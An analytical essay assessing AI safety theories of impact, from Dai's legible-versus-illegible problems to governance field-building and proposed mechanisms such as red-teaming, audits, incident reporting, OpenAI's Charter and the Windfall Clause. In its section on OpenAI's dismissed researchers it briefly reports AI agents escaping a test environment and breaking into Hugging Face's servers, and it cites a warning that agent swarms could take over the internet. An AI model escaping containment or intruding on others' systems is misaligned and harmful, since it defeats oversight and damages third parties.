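In November 2025, Dai argued that work on legible safety problems can do more harm than good. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI system until it appears to be solved. They may deploy despite an illegible problem because they don't see it. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concluded that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

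Critch had given preference learning a low score for similar reasons, and Dai presented the argument partly as a generalisation of such debates. An invented timetable shows how much depends on the leaders. Without extra effort, researchers take until year 10 to solve a problem that leaders know about and until year 12 to solve a hidden one.

| Extra effort | Leaders wait until known problems are solved | Leaders deploy in year 8 regardless |
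|---|---|---|
| None | Deployment in year 10, two years before the hidden problem is solved | Both problems open |
| Solve the known problem by year 7 | Deployment in year 7, five years too early | Only the hidden problem open |
| Make leaders aware of the hidden problem | Deployment in year 12, with both solved | Both problems open |

If leaders wait, work on the known problem does harm and raising awareness is the best choice. If they don't, only work on the known problem helps.

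Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that the argument could be restated for whichever problems do delay deployment. This is fair, but it makes the argument much narrower, since nobody has shown that there are many such problems.

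In a footnote, Dai gives another objection, from Paul Christiano, that people may need to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, to gain the skills for a less legible one. Another commenter thought many safety researchers already follow Dai's reasoning by choosing problems that AI companies neglect. If so, Dai and these researchers may disagree mainly about which dangers companies will recognise without help.

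Dai's post gave no examples of illegible problems because Dai feared they would distract readers. After many requests, Dai listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One is that advanced AI might concentrate power by making very large organisations more efficient. Another is that AI systems are weak at philosophy, which could lead to disastrous mistakes about what to value. Many people might accept that these problems matter, but a problem can also be obscure because it is unimportant, and a researcher whose proposal fails can always say that the reviewers didn't understand it. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* (2026), the page for an interview with Dai, assumes that illegible problems are important by calling them "crucially important issues that aren't on almost anyone's radar".

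A theory of impact can make it harder to work on such problems. In an exchange with Dai, someone who had considered philosophical work on AI safety said that people in the field had little desire for it and probably wouldn't use it to inform deployment unless its author also put a lot of effort into meeting and persuading the right people. A reviewer who expects research to have a user would reject the work for that reason. Dai's argument suggests funding the persuasion first, since the lack of a user may be the most pressing problem.

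### Which way the bias runs

A preference for work that is easy to explain would not obviously help governance. A governance project may depend on an election, a minister's attention and several years of negotiation, while technical researchers can name a particular company and tool. The effect of such a preference is easier to predict for narrower kinds of work.

| Work | Intended user | Predicted effect on its score |
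|---|---|---|
| Compliance tools | Companies that already have to follow a rule | Large gain |
| Evaluations | Developers and regulators judging a new model | Gain |
| Model laws (draft text for legislators) | Legislators who could introduce the text | Gain |
| Fundamental theory | Often unknown | Loss |
| Quiet relationship-building | Officials the applicant may be unable to name | Large loss |

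Compliance tools should gain most from the method, even though their effect on catastrophic risk may be small and companies would often pay for them anyway. Model laws gain only if reviewers consider whether the laws would be adopted and stop there. Reviewers who also consider the laws' effects may mark them down, because, as Muehlhauser found, it is hard to tell whether a policy goal would do good or harm.

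Relationship-building is at a particular disadvantage because describing the work in a grant application can ruin it. An official who discovers that an application names them as someone to influence may stop returning the applicant's calls. If Dafoe was right that about 80 percent of the value of governance research lies outside the written product, reviewers who credit only documents will miss most of that value.

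If the charge is right, then, work should shift within each field more than between fields. Governance researchers would write more draft laws and spend less time getting to know officials, and technical researchers would build more tests and develop less theory. Ngo's list fits this, since it mixes technical and political work and nearly all of it is easy to explain to a politician, but it is one critic's impression. There is also evidence against the charge. More people are estimated to work on reverse engineering than on pragmatic interpretability, and the Long-Term Future Fund has given grants to people with vague theories.

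A funder could test for this bias by asking two groups of reviewers to rank the same past projects, with one group seeing each project's research plan and its path to impact, and the other seeing only the plan. If the method favours work that is easy to explain, the first group should rank compliance tools and evaluations higher than the second group does, and theory lower. To tell whether that difference was a mistake, the funder would also need to know how the projects turned out. It could measure early results such as adoption, but not the effect on catastrophic risk.

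### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to reserve a share of the budget for exploratory work and not require those applicants to say who will use their results. The main drawback is that the funder can't tell for years whether the reserve is working. If one exploratory grant in fifty produces a breakthrough, a fund that makes ten such grants a year has about an 82 percent chance of funding no breakthroughs in a given year. It would need to make grants for about three and a half years to have an even chance of funding at least one, and the research itself would take more time. Applicants would also have a good reason to relabel rejected proposals as exploratory.

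A funder can instead judge people, as Lukas Gloor recommended for hiring and as the Long-Term Future Fund sometimes did. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* suggested that groundbreaking research may need people who are exceptionally driven and willing to work for years without legible output, and that the field had not tried very hard to find them. Those qualities are hard to see in an application, so reviewers may fall back on reputation and credentials, which are easier to assess, and favour people they already know. Wentworth's proposal to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist could have this effect, even though Wentworth said that the degree itself did not matter.

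Funders could also ask exploratory researchers what would change their minds. A theorist might agree to stop if, after two years, the theory predicts nothing about real models that simpler methods can't. Someone working on an illegible problem could name a group of decision-makers and a date by which some of them should have started to take it seriously. Newton could have answered this kind of question, since it doesn't require a story about eventual uses. But it still favours people who are good at explaining themselves, and a researcher at the start of a difficult problem may not know what failure would look like. A funder could wait to ask until renewal, when the researcher knows more, but would then be funding the first period largely on trust.

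## Checking the record: expertise and access

A funder who pays for people largely on trust can at least see later what became of them. The field-building theory holds that experts trained early gain what Dafoe called "trusted access" to the people in power. It suits this kind of review because many of the people it concerned have public careers, and by December 2026 a reviewer could check much of it against events.

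### Five links that could have failed

The review starts from the theory as its author wrote it before anyone knew the outcome, and splits it into steps that could each have failed. Dafoe named no date, job or decision in his essay, so the five steps below are a reconstruction, and a critic might reasonably have made them stricter.

| Link | Evidence needed | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
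| Programs trained credible people | A full list of participants, and what they could do before and after | Applicants who narrowly missed a place |
| They reached influential posts | Job histories for everyone, including those who left the field | Whoever would otherwise have got the post |
| Decision-makers asked for their advice | Invitations, appointments and meeting records | The other experts whom the same people consulted |
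| The advice changed a decision | Drafts from before and after, and accounts from those who decided | What the decision-makers already planned to do |
| The decision held | A rule, budget or body that still works years later | Whether someone else would have brought it about by then |

The last column is the easiest to skip. Suppose a minister would adopt a policy 70 percent of the time without an adviser and 80 percent of the time with an adviser who recommends it. Of every eight adoptions that follow the adviser's recommendation, seven would have happened anyway. The adviser may well remember all eight as successes.

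A reviewer assessing a training program should also decide which participants to track before finding out where they ended up, because any program can name a few alumni with impressive jobs.

### Training and jobs

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe founded, runs three-month fellowships for people who want to work on AI policy. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of fellows that year as 81, but its director's introduction gives 74. They were selected from 18,000 applications. A year after their fellowship, about 60 percent of alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance. Most of the others were studying, had temporary jobs or worked in another field.

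These figures show that fellows tend to enter the field, but not that the fellowship caused them to. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a job advertisement, gives an acceptance rate of 0.5 percent and mentions that past fellows include senior government officials and a Nobel Peace Prize nominee. Such people might have done well anyway. Suppose 45 percent of the applicants who just missed a place also found governance jobs. The fellowship would then account for only about 12 of the 49 governance jobs found by the 81 fellows. GovAI has built its first full database of alumni careers, and could make this comparison by adding the applicants who just missed a place.

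For the second link, looking at a small group from GovAI's beginning is a rough check against selecting only people who succeeded. GovAI started in 2017 as a program of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *FHI Final Report*, a history by the institute's researcher Anders Sandberg, includes a photograph of nine people at the launch. According to GovAI's *Team*, Dafoe is now a senior director at Google DeepMind, Ben Garfinkel runs GovAI and Baobao Zhang is a professor of political science. Jade Leung became an adviser to the British prime minister. Carrick Flynn ran for the US Congress in 2022 and lost the primary, although a committee funded mostly by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had spent more than $10 million supporting him.

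Two of the nine reached senior posts in a government or a leading AI company, a striking result for a subject most people then considered eccentric. GovAI's current list of 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows is harder to interpret. It includes four people at Google DeepMind, but also Richard Danzig, who was US Secretary of the Navy long before GovAI existed.

People from the field clearly reached influential posts, but it is much less clear who would have held them otherwise. Governments and companies were hiring quickly after 2022, and few candidates had spent years on AI governance, so the field's early start probably helped.

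### The closure in Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had given the institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Much of the grant remained unspent, and the institute lost lead researchers and most of a promising junior group. GovAI left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions.

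Sandberg mostly blames bureaucracy. It took 308 emails to get a small, already approved grant into the institute's account, and one administrator turned that number into a unit called "the Oxford". But Sandberg also admits that the institute put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would sound to the rest of the university. This is an insider's account, and the faculty might describe the same events differently.

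Parliament had invited eight of the institute's researchers to give presentations, yet the institute could not keep the support of the department that housed it. Under Dafoe's theory, losing an institution matters less than losing its people, and many of them continued their work elsewhere. By the end of 2025 GovAI had 40 full-time staff, about as many as the institute had at its peak. The unspent money and the years of frozen hiring were still a loss, at a time when, under the theory, people needed to be trained early.

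### Advisers in government

Jade Leung is the clearest case of trusted access. She co-founded GovAI and then led governance work at OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. In October 2023 she joined the team behind Britain's AI Safety Institute, and she became the institute's chief technology officer. By then it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute (its later name). In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, and *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* says she would report directly to him and to the technology secretary. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* announced her appointment as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

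Her appointment can't explain why the institute exists, because the government had set up the task force that became the institute months before she arrived, and had chosen a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, to lead it. Other people from the field may have influenced ministers earlier.

Some GovAI staff have also worked on secondment at Britain's science department and at the OECD. The European Commission's research centre asked GovAI staff for their opinions on the scope of the EU's AI law, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* describes joint work with the British institute on safety cases. GovAI says that requests for its advice grew in 2025, but does not say how many it received or how many other groups received similar requests.

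In the United States, the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in federal agencies and congressional offices. One of its co-founders, Remco Zwetsloot, wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk with Dafoe. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of the institute. The third link therefore holds well, especially in Britain. Officials repeatedly sought advice from people the field had trained and gave some of them permanent jobs.

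### From advice to decisions

A request for advice is easier to document than its effect. On 29 November 2026 the British institute's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, and his office published their message the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). That same day, Burnham warned that the world was at a "tipping point" on AI. Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that he was also telling parliament about a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, which he said AI tools had enabled. The attack alone could explain the warning. To credit the letter, a reviewer would need to see what Burnham planned to say before he received it.

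Two other cases come closer to a decision. GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Dafoe and two others signed Google DeepMind's announcement of its safety framework in May 2024. Both men probably influenced the details. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had already published similar frameworks, and governments were about to ask companies for them at a summit in Seoul, so Google DeepMind might well have produced one without Dafoe. Earlier drafts, with a record of who proposed each change, would help settle how much either man contributed.

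In early 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun testing leading companies' models before their public release. People from the AI safety field helped carry out this change in company practice, but they may not have caused it, since companies had already agreed to such testing in principle at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

The evidence for the fourth link is suggestive at best. Field-building seems to have affected how governments and companies carried out some decisions, but there is little public evidence that it changed which decisions they made. That could be because advisers had little effect, or because officials rarely publish the drafts and conversations that would show their influence.

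### The reaction against the network

Groups that share a funder can all lose credibility at once. Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In October 2023, press reports described Horizon's fellows as part of a billionaire-funded network shaping AI policy in Washington. Critics thought the network drew lawmakers' attention to extinction and away from present harms such as discrimination, and that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would protect the largest companies.

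Congressional offices choose their own fellows, but one donor had helped fund the candidates they chose from. Critics fairly objected that this can narrow the range of advice the offices receive. A reviewer who counts placements as successes should also consider the distrust they create.

The distrust reached the American AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in late 2023. Some staff at the agency that housed the institute reportedly threatened to resign over the planned appointment of Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety, because of his links to effective altruism. Christiano, who had argued with Critch about alignment in 2020, got the job in April 2024. In June 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included opposing foreign rules that burden American companies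 and serving as industry's main contact for voluntary testing. It continued to work on cyber and biological risks.

The backlash against effective altruists probably made this change easier, but a new administration that wanted less regulation had enough reason to make it anyway.

Britain's institute also dropped "safety" from its name. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when ministers gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security, according to a note added to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. The international network of such institutes now has "measurement, evaluation and science" in its title instead. But the British institute is now working under its third prime minister, and it says the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with it. In both countries the capacity to test models outlasted the original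 mission, though Britain protected that mission better.

### Power inside OpenAI

People connected to AI safety held votes on OpenAI's board, which gave them more than an advisory role. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board as part of the arrangement. He left in 2021, the year Helen Toner joined. She had worked for Open Philanthropy and then for the Georgetown think tank it launched. The entrepreneur Tasha McCauley was also a director. Toner and McCauley now sit on GovAI's board.

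On 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley and two other directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave the public few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered them jobs. Within five days Altman agreed to return, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats.

The two sides still explain the removal differently. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information for years, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that trust had broken down. It found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision.

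This was a good test of whether reaching a powerful position is enough, but if the law firm was right, it was not a clean test of whether insiders can stop an unsafe product. The directors had the legal authority to decide, which is more than Dafoe's trusted advisers would normally have, but they lacked the support of employees and investors. A theory of impact that ends with an expert taking part in the decision leaves out the other people who can reverse it.

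Employees have even less protection. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Three months earlier, a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts of what followed:

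- *OpenAI* said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not give details.
- *The researchers* accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. According to their letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

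Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. On either account, the researchers lost their influence because their employer stopped trusting them.

The fifth link is therefore the weakest. The British institute lasted, the American one changed its purpose, and Altman's removal was reversed within a week. The latest case is still open. The three researchers, who no longer have their jobs, also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, and it may still do so.

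## Checking the record: the proposed mechanisms

In September 2026, OpenAI promised to admit outside monitors, but the idea was at least six years old. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues had suggested giving independent auditors privileged access to an AI company's private information so that they could check the company's safety claims.

Governance researchers proposed many such mechanisms between 2018 and 2021. These proposals are easier to score than private advice, because anyone can see whether a legislature passed a law or a company signed a contract. It is still hard to tell whether the early research influenced those decisions.

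Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, including red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, and sharing information about AI incidents. In his 2018 research agenda, Dafoe considered international agencies and protection for whistleblowers. In its Charter, published the same year, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a responsible rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit early to giving away part of any enormous profits.

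| Lever | Proposed by | Request or expectation | Form by December 2026 | Held under pressure? | Did the early research contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercises | Brundage and colleagues | Developers run them and share methods | Normal practice at leading companies; a duty under EU law for the most capable models | Yes, though a US reporting rule did not | Probably, to the US definition |
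| Outside audits | Brundage and colleagues | A task force works out how to run and fund them | Voluntary testing and new company promises | Partly; California's governor vetoed a legal duty | Possibly |
| Incident sharing | Brundage and colleagues | Developers report failures through shared channels | Legal duties in California and the EU | Too early to tell | Possibly |
| Safety bounties | Brundage and colleagues | Developers pay outsiders who find faults | Some companies pay them | Yes | Possibly |
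| Hardware controls | Brundage and colleagues | Secure chips and exact measurement of computing power | Laws use computing power to decide which models they cover | Partly | Possibly |
| Whistleblower protection | Dafoe | May be needed, depending on how hard safety is | Californian law since January 2026 | Too early to tell | Unclear |
| International safety agency | Dafoe | Feasible, and worth pursuing | None | Not tested | No visible effect |
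| Helping a rival | OpenAI | OpenAI stops competing near the end of a race | Never used; missing from OpenAI's 2026 principles | No | OpenAI wrote it |
| Windfall Clause | O'Keefe and colleagues | Companies sign before large profits are likely | No known signatory | Not tested | No visible effect |

### Red teams, audits and incident reports

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders could seldom tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make *verifiable claims*, which are falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence. They pointed out that passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, technologies and institutions behind it, not the manufacturer's publicity. They also expected their mechanisms to let the public and policymakers make more specific demands of developers. Critch published a similar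 idea later that year.

Red-teaming spread furthest. In 2020 some companies already had red teams, but few had much expertise. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest new models to report their red-team results to the government.

The early research seems to have influenced the wording of that order. Brundage and colleagues had defined a red-team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by dedicated teams using an attacker's methods. The order's definition was "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and it also mentioned dedicated teams and adversarial methods. Coincidence is unlikely, although the drafters may have found the wording in a later text. The match is evidence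 that the research shaped a definition, but not that it caused the order.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Companies continued red-teaming anyway, because a model that fails in public can lose them customers.

Audits have made less progress. Brundage and colleagues described four possible arrangements: an independent body with government-backed powers, audits of one government agency by another, audits by private experts, and internal audits with published results. They left open who would pay. Governments later set up institutes that test models if companies agree. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions.

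California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which has no audit requirement.

The companies then volunteered something similar. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting independent evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's reply that giving them "employee-like access" was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than three months earlier, and that break-in probably did more to prompt the promises than a report from 2020. Under the promises, the companies still choose whom they admit.

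Companies often have an incentive not to share incidents. If disclosing a failure would cost a company $10 million in lost business but save ten others $3 million each, the overall gain would be $20 million, but the company would still have good reason to keep quiet. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a trusted third party could collect reports and remove the names. California instead made reporting compulsory. SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models.

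The best-known mechanism of the period is missing from the ten recommendations. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework that set out which safeguards a model would need if it had particular dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Compliance with these frameworks is easier to check than compliance with ethical principles, but the companies can rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, partly because its competitors were not bound by anything similar.

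SB 53 made publishing a framework a legal duty. A company may still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. The law therefore makes the weakening visible without preventing it, which is roughly what verifiable claims can achieve on their own. Brundage and colleagues had described this limit, and thought that governments would also have to change developers' incentives.

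### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter contains an unusual commitment. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

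OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival shared its values, how close the rival was to success and who was ahead. The promise is also weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Suppose OpenAI and a competitor each have a 60 percent chance of success within two years. The competitor passes the threshold, but it is not clearly going to succeed first, so OpenAI can keep competing.

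OpenAI treated the promise as part of its design for some time. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. Meanwhile, the competition grew. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come more slowly without the two companies' rivalry, and Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames their split for a race-like dynamic.

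One company's restraint may achieve little, as an episode in early 2026 shows. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February.

Two months later, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*, and they did not include the promise to assist a rival. Desmarais concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which goes slightly beyond the evidence because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but he named no condition that would trigger this cooperation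 and did not offer to stop competing. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work on AI and public policy. The company had already removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

The rival chief executives did both want AI development to slow down that autumn, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, which also reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. They proposed that everyone slow down together, which is easier for a company to accept than helping a competitor win.

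### A contract for enormous profits

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign the Windfall Clause before any of them had a serious prospect of a windfall. The payments would work like an income tax, with rates that depend on how a company's profits compare with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Part of profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part to give away |
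|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

Signing would have looked cheap in 2019. If a company had a 1 percent chance of such profits and discounted future payments at about 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, even if it had to pay every year forever. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in cash. (A discount rate of exactly 10 percent over 41 years gives a cost nearer $1 billion, but the argument survives.)

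We know of no company that has signed the clause. The closest equivalent is the cap on returns that OpenAI once described as a way to share the benefits of AI. OpenAI introduced the cap in early 2019, before the clause appeared, so the clause can't have been the cause. OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, which left a nonprofit foundation in control of the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, complains that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

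The clause had an advantage over a tax because its supporters needed to persuade only individual companies, not a political majority. It could also send money abroad. But its expected cost was low only because a windfall was unlikely. If the chance of a windfall rose from 1 to 10 percent, the expected cost would rise tenfold, to about $6.5 billion. By April 2026, when Desmarais put Anthropic's valuation at $800 billion, investors clearly thought very large profits were possible.

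The legal case weakens for the same reason. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American courts judge a company's gift by its expected cost at the time of the promise. They compared the clause to Facebook's 2005 stock options for Mark Zuckerberg, which were reasonable pay when issued but later brought him more than $5.3 billion. A company that signed now would find it harder to argue that the expected cost is small.

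Few companies would owe anything yet. Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, slightly above the threshold of 0.1 percent of a world economy of roughly $117 trillion. It would have owed 1 percent of its profit above that threshold, or about $150 million. The clause has failed to attract signatories, but nobody has tested whether a company would honour it.

### Agreements between countries

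Dafoe described four kinds of international institution. The weakest would only set safety standards. The second would also decide who had broken them, so that countries could impose sanctions. The third could enforce its decisions itself. The strongest would have a monopoly on dangerous AI development, like the nuclear authority proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Dafoe thought the standard-setting agency was "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible".

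No such agency existed by December 2026. The national institutes have a network for comparing their testing methods, but they cannot set binding standards. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a declaration that six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

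Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Eight years after Dafoe's agenda, governments were still discussing whether to build the kind of institution he had thought feasible.

Dafoe's account of the obstacles has held up better than his optimism. He expected agreement to be easier when countries know what compliance means, can verify it quickly, lose little if another country cheats and have little reason to cheat themselves. He thought AI looked unpromising on all four counts. The signatories of the Paris Call avoided the problem by setting no limits that anyone could break. Dafoe also hoped the fairly cooperative relationship between China and the West would help, but it has since become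 much worse.

### Did law follow techniques or events?

Critch claimed that lawmakers find it easier to demand something of companies once researchers have shown how to do it. If so, laws should tend to follow the techniques they rely on. The main alternative is that laws follow public events.

| Measure | What it relies on | Was that available? | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Red-team tests | Yes, in early form by 2020 | The release of ChatGPT |
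| EU rules for general-purpose models, agreed in December 2023 | Tests and ways to reduce very large risks | Only partly | The release of ChatGPT |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes | The veto of SB 1047 |
| US call to replace encryption, December 2026 | New encryption standards | Yes, since 2024 | The discovery of weaknesses in older methods |

The encryption case best separates the two explanations. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and withheld their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the government's "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers.

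The government had published the first of those standards in August 2024, after about eight years of work. Anthropic and OpenAI still expected their own migration to take several more years, but after the discovery they moved it up to the first half of 2027. On 2 December the government urged organisations to switch faster, and eight large companies supported the call that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). So the urgency came mostly from the discovery rather than from the technique, which had been ready for two years.

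The technique still mattered a lot, because without the standards the government could have warned people that their encryption was weak but could not have told them what to use instead. Cryptographers deserve the credit for that preparation, since they had been trying to break each other's systems for decades. We see no sign that the AI governance proposals of 2018 to 2021 contributed.

European law partly supports Critch. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Legislators had begun to discuss general-purpose models before ChatGPT appeared, but they wrote most of the rules for these models afterward. The rules require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, some of which nobody can measure reliably, so a legislature can impose a requirement before anyone knows how to meet it.

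Enforcing the demand is harder. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them to as late as December 2027, largely because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The law passed even though techniques were missing, but their absence gave its critics a good argument for delay.

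One example from fairness predates ChatGPT, so public excitement about ChatGPT can't explain it. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring employers that used certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias. The audits rely on simple arithmetic. If a tool selects 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, the second group's *impact ratio* is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Regulators had used similar ratios since the 1970s, so employers couldn't reasonably object that nobody knew how to calculate one. This fits Critch's theory well, but the technique was much older than the research he was recommending.

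California's experience suggests that opposition from companies can matter more than whether the techniques a law relies on are ready. Koen Holtman, a commenter who had worked on medical equipment, was right that outside auditors can check a company's records without any new science. Yet the audit requirement failed with SB 1047, while SB 53 mostly made mandatory what leading companies already did. Ready techniques make a law cheaper for companies to obey, so they may help it pass by reducing lobbying against it rather than by persuading lawmakers that it is feasible. Telling which explanation is right would require comparing proposed rules whose techniques are equally ready but that companies oppose to different degrees.

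In 2018 Dafoe considered a version of the alternative theory in which companies' incentives might improve "after a few accidents" led to lawsuits, consumer pressure or regulation. He noted that this assumes recoverable accidents will come before an unrecoverable one. The promises of September 2026 followed a recoverable accident. Together, the cases suggest that events mostly determine when governments act, and that available techniques affect what governments can ask for and how soon they can enforce it.

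### What the proposals missed

Dafoe's agenda cited a survey in which the typical AI expert saw about a 10 percent chance of radically transformative AI within ten years and about 25 percent within twenty. He warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable. Eight years later, the head of a leading company was warning of a disaster within six months, and AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind widely used encryption. One outcome can't refute a 10 percent forecast, but people who expected decades of preparation would have chosen mechanisms that were too slow. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law in force, and in that time language models went from a specialist tool to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

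ChatGPT had a political effect that the early proposals barely considered. Dafoe wrote that questions about domestic politics were "generally less relevant to short timelines", but public reaction mattered within five years. He deserves some credit for discussing the Soviet satellite Sputnik in the same section. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower tried to persuade the public that the launch was unimportant, but it changed US technology policy within months. Similarly, specialists had been using language models comparable to ChatGPT for some time before the public noticed. In 2018 Dafoe thought the closest thing to a Sputnik moment for AI had been a program's victories at the board game Go, which mainly impressed people in East Asia.

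The September 2026 call for a slowdown is weak evidence of success for people who had warned about racing since 2018, because companies also had other reasons to make it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argued that spending billions to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Suppose the call had a 30 percent chance of happening if fear of a race was the main motive and a 25 percent chance if money was. Someone who began 50 percent confident that fear was the main motive should end at only about 55 percent.

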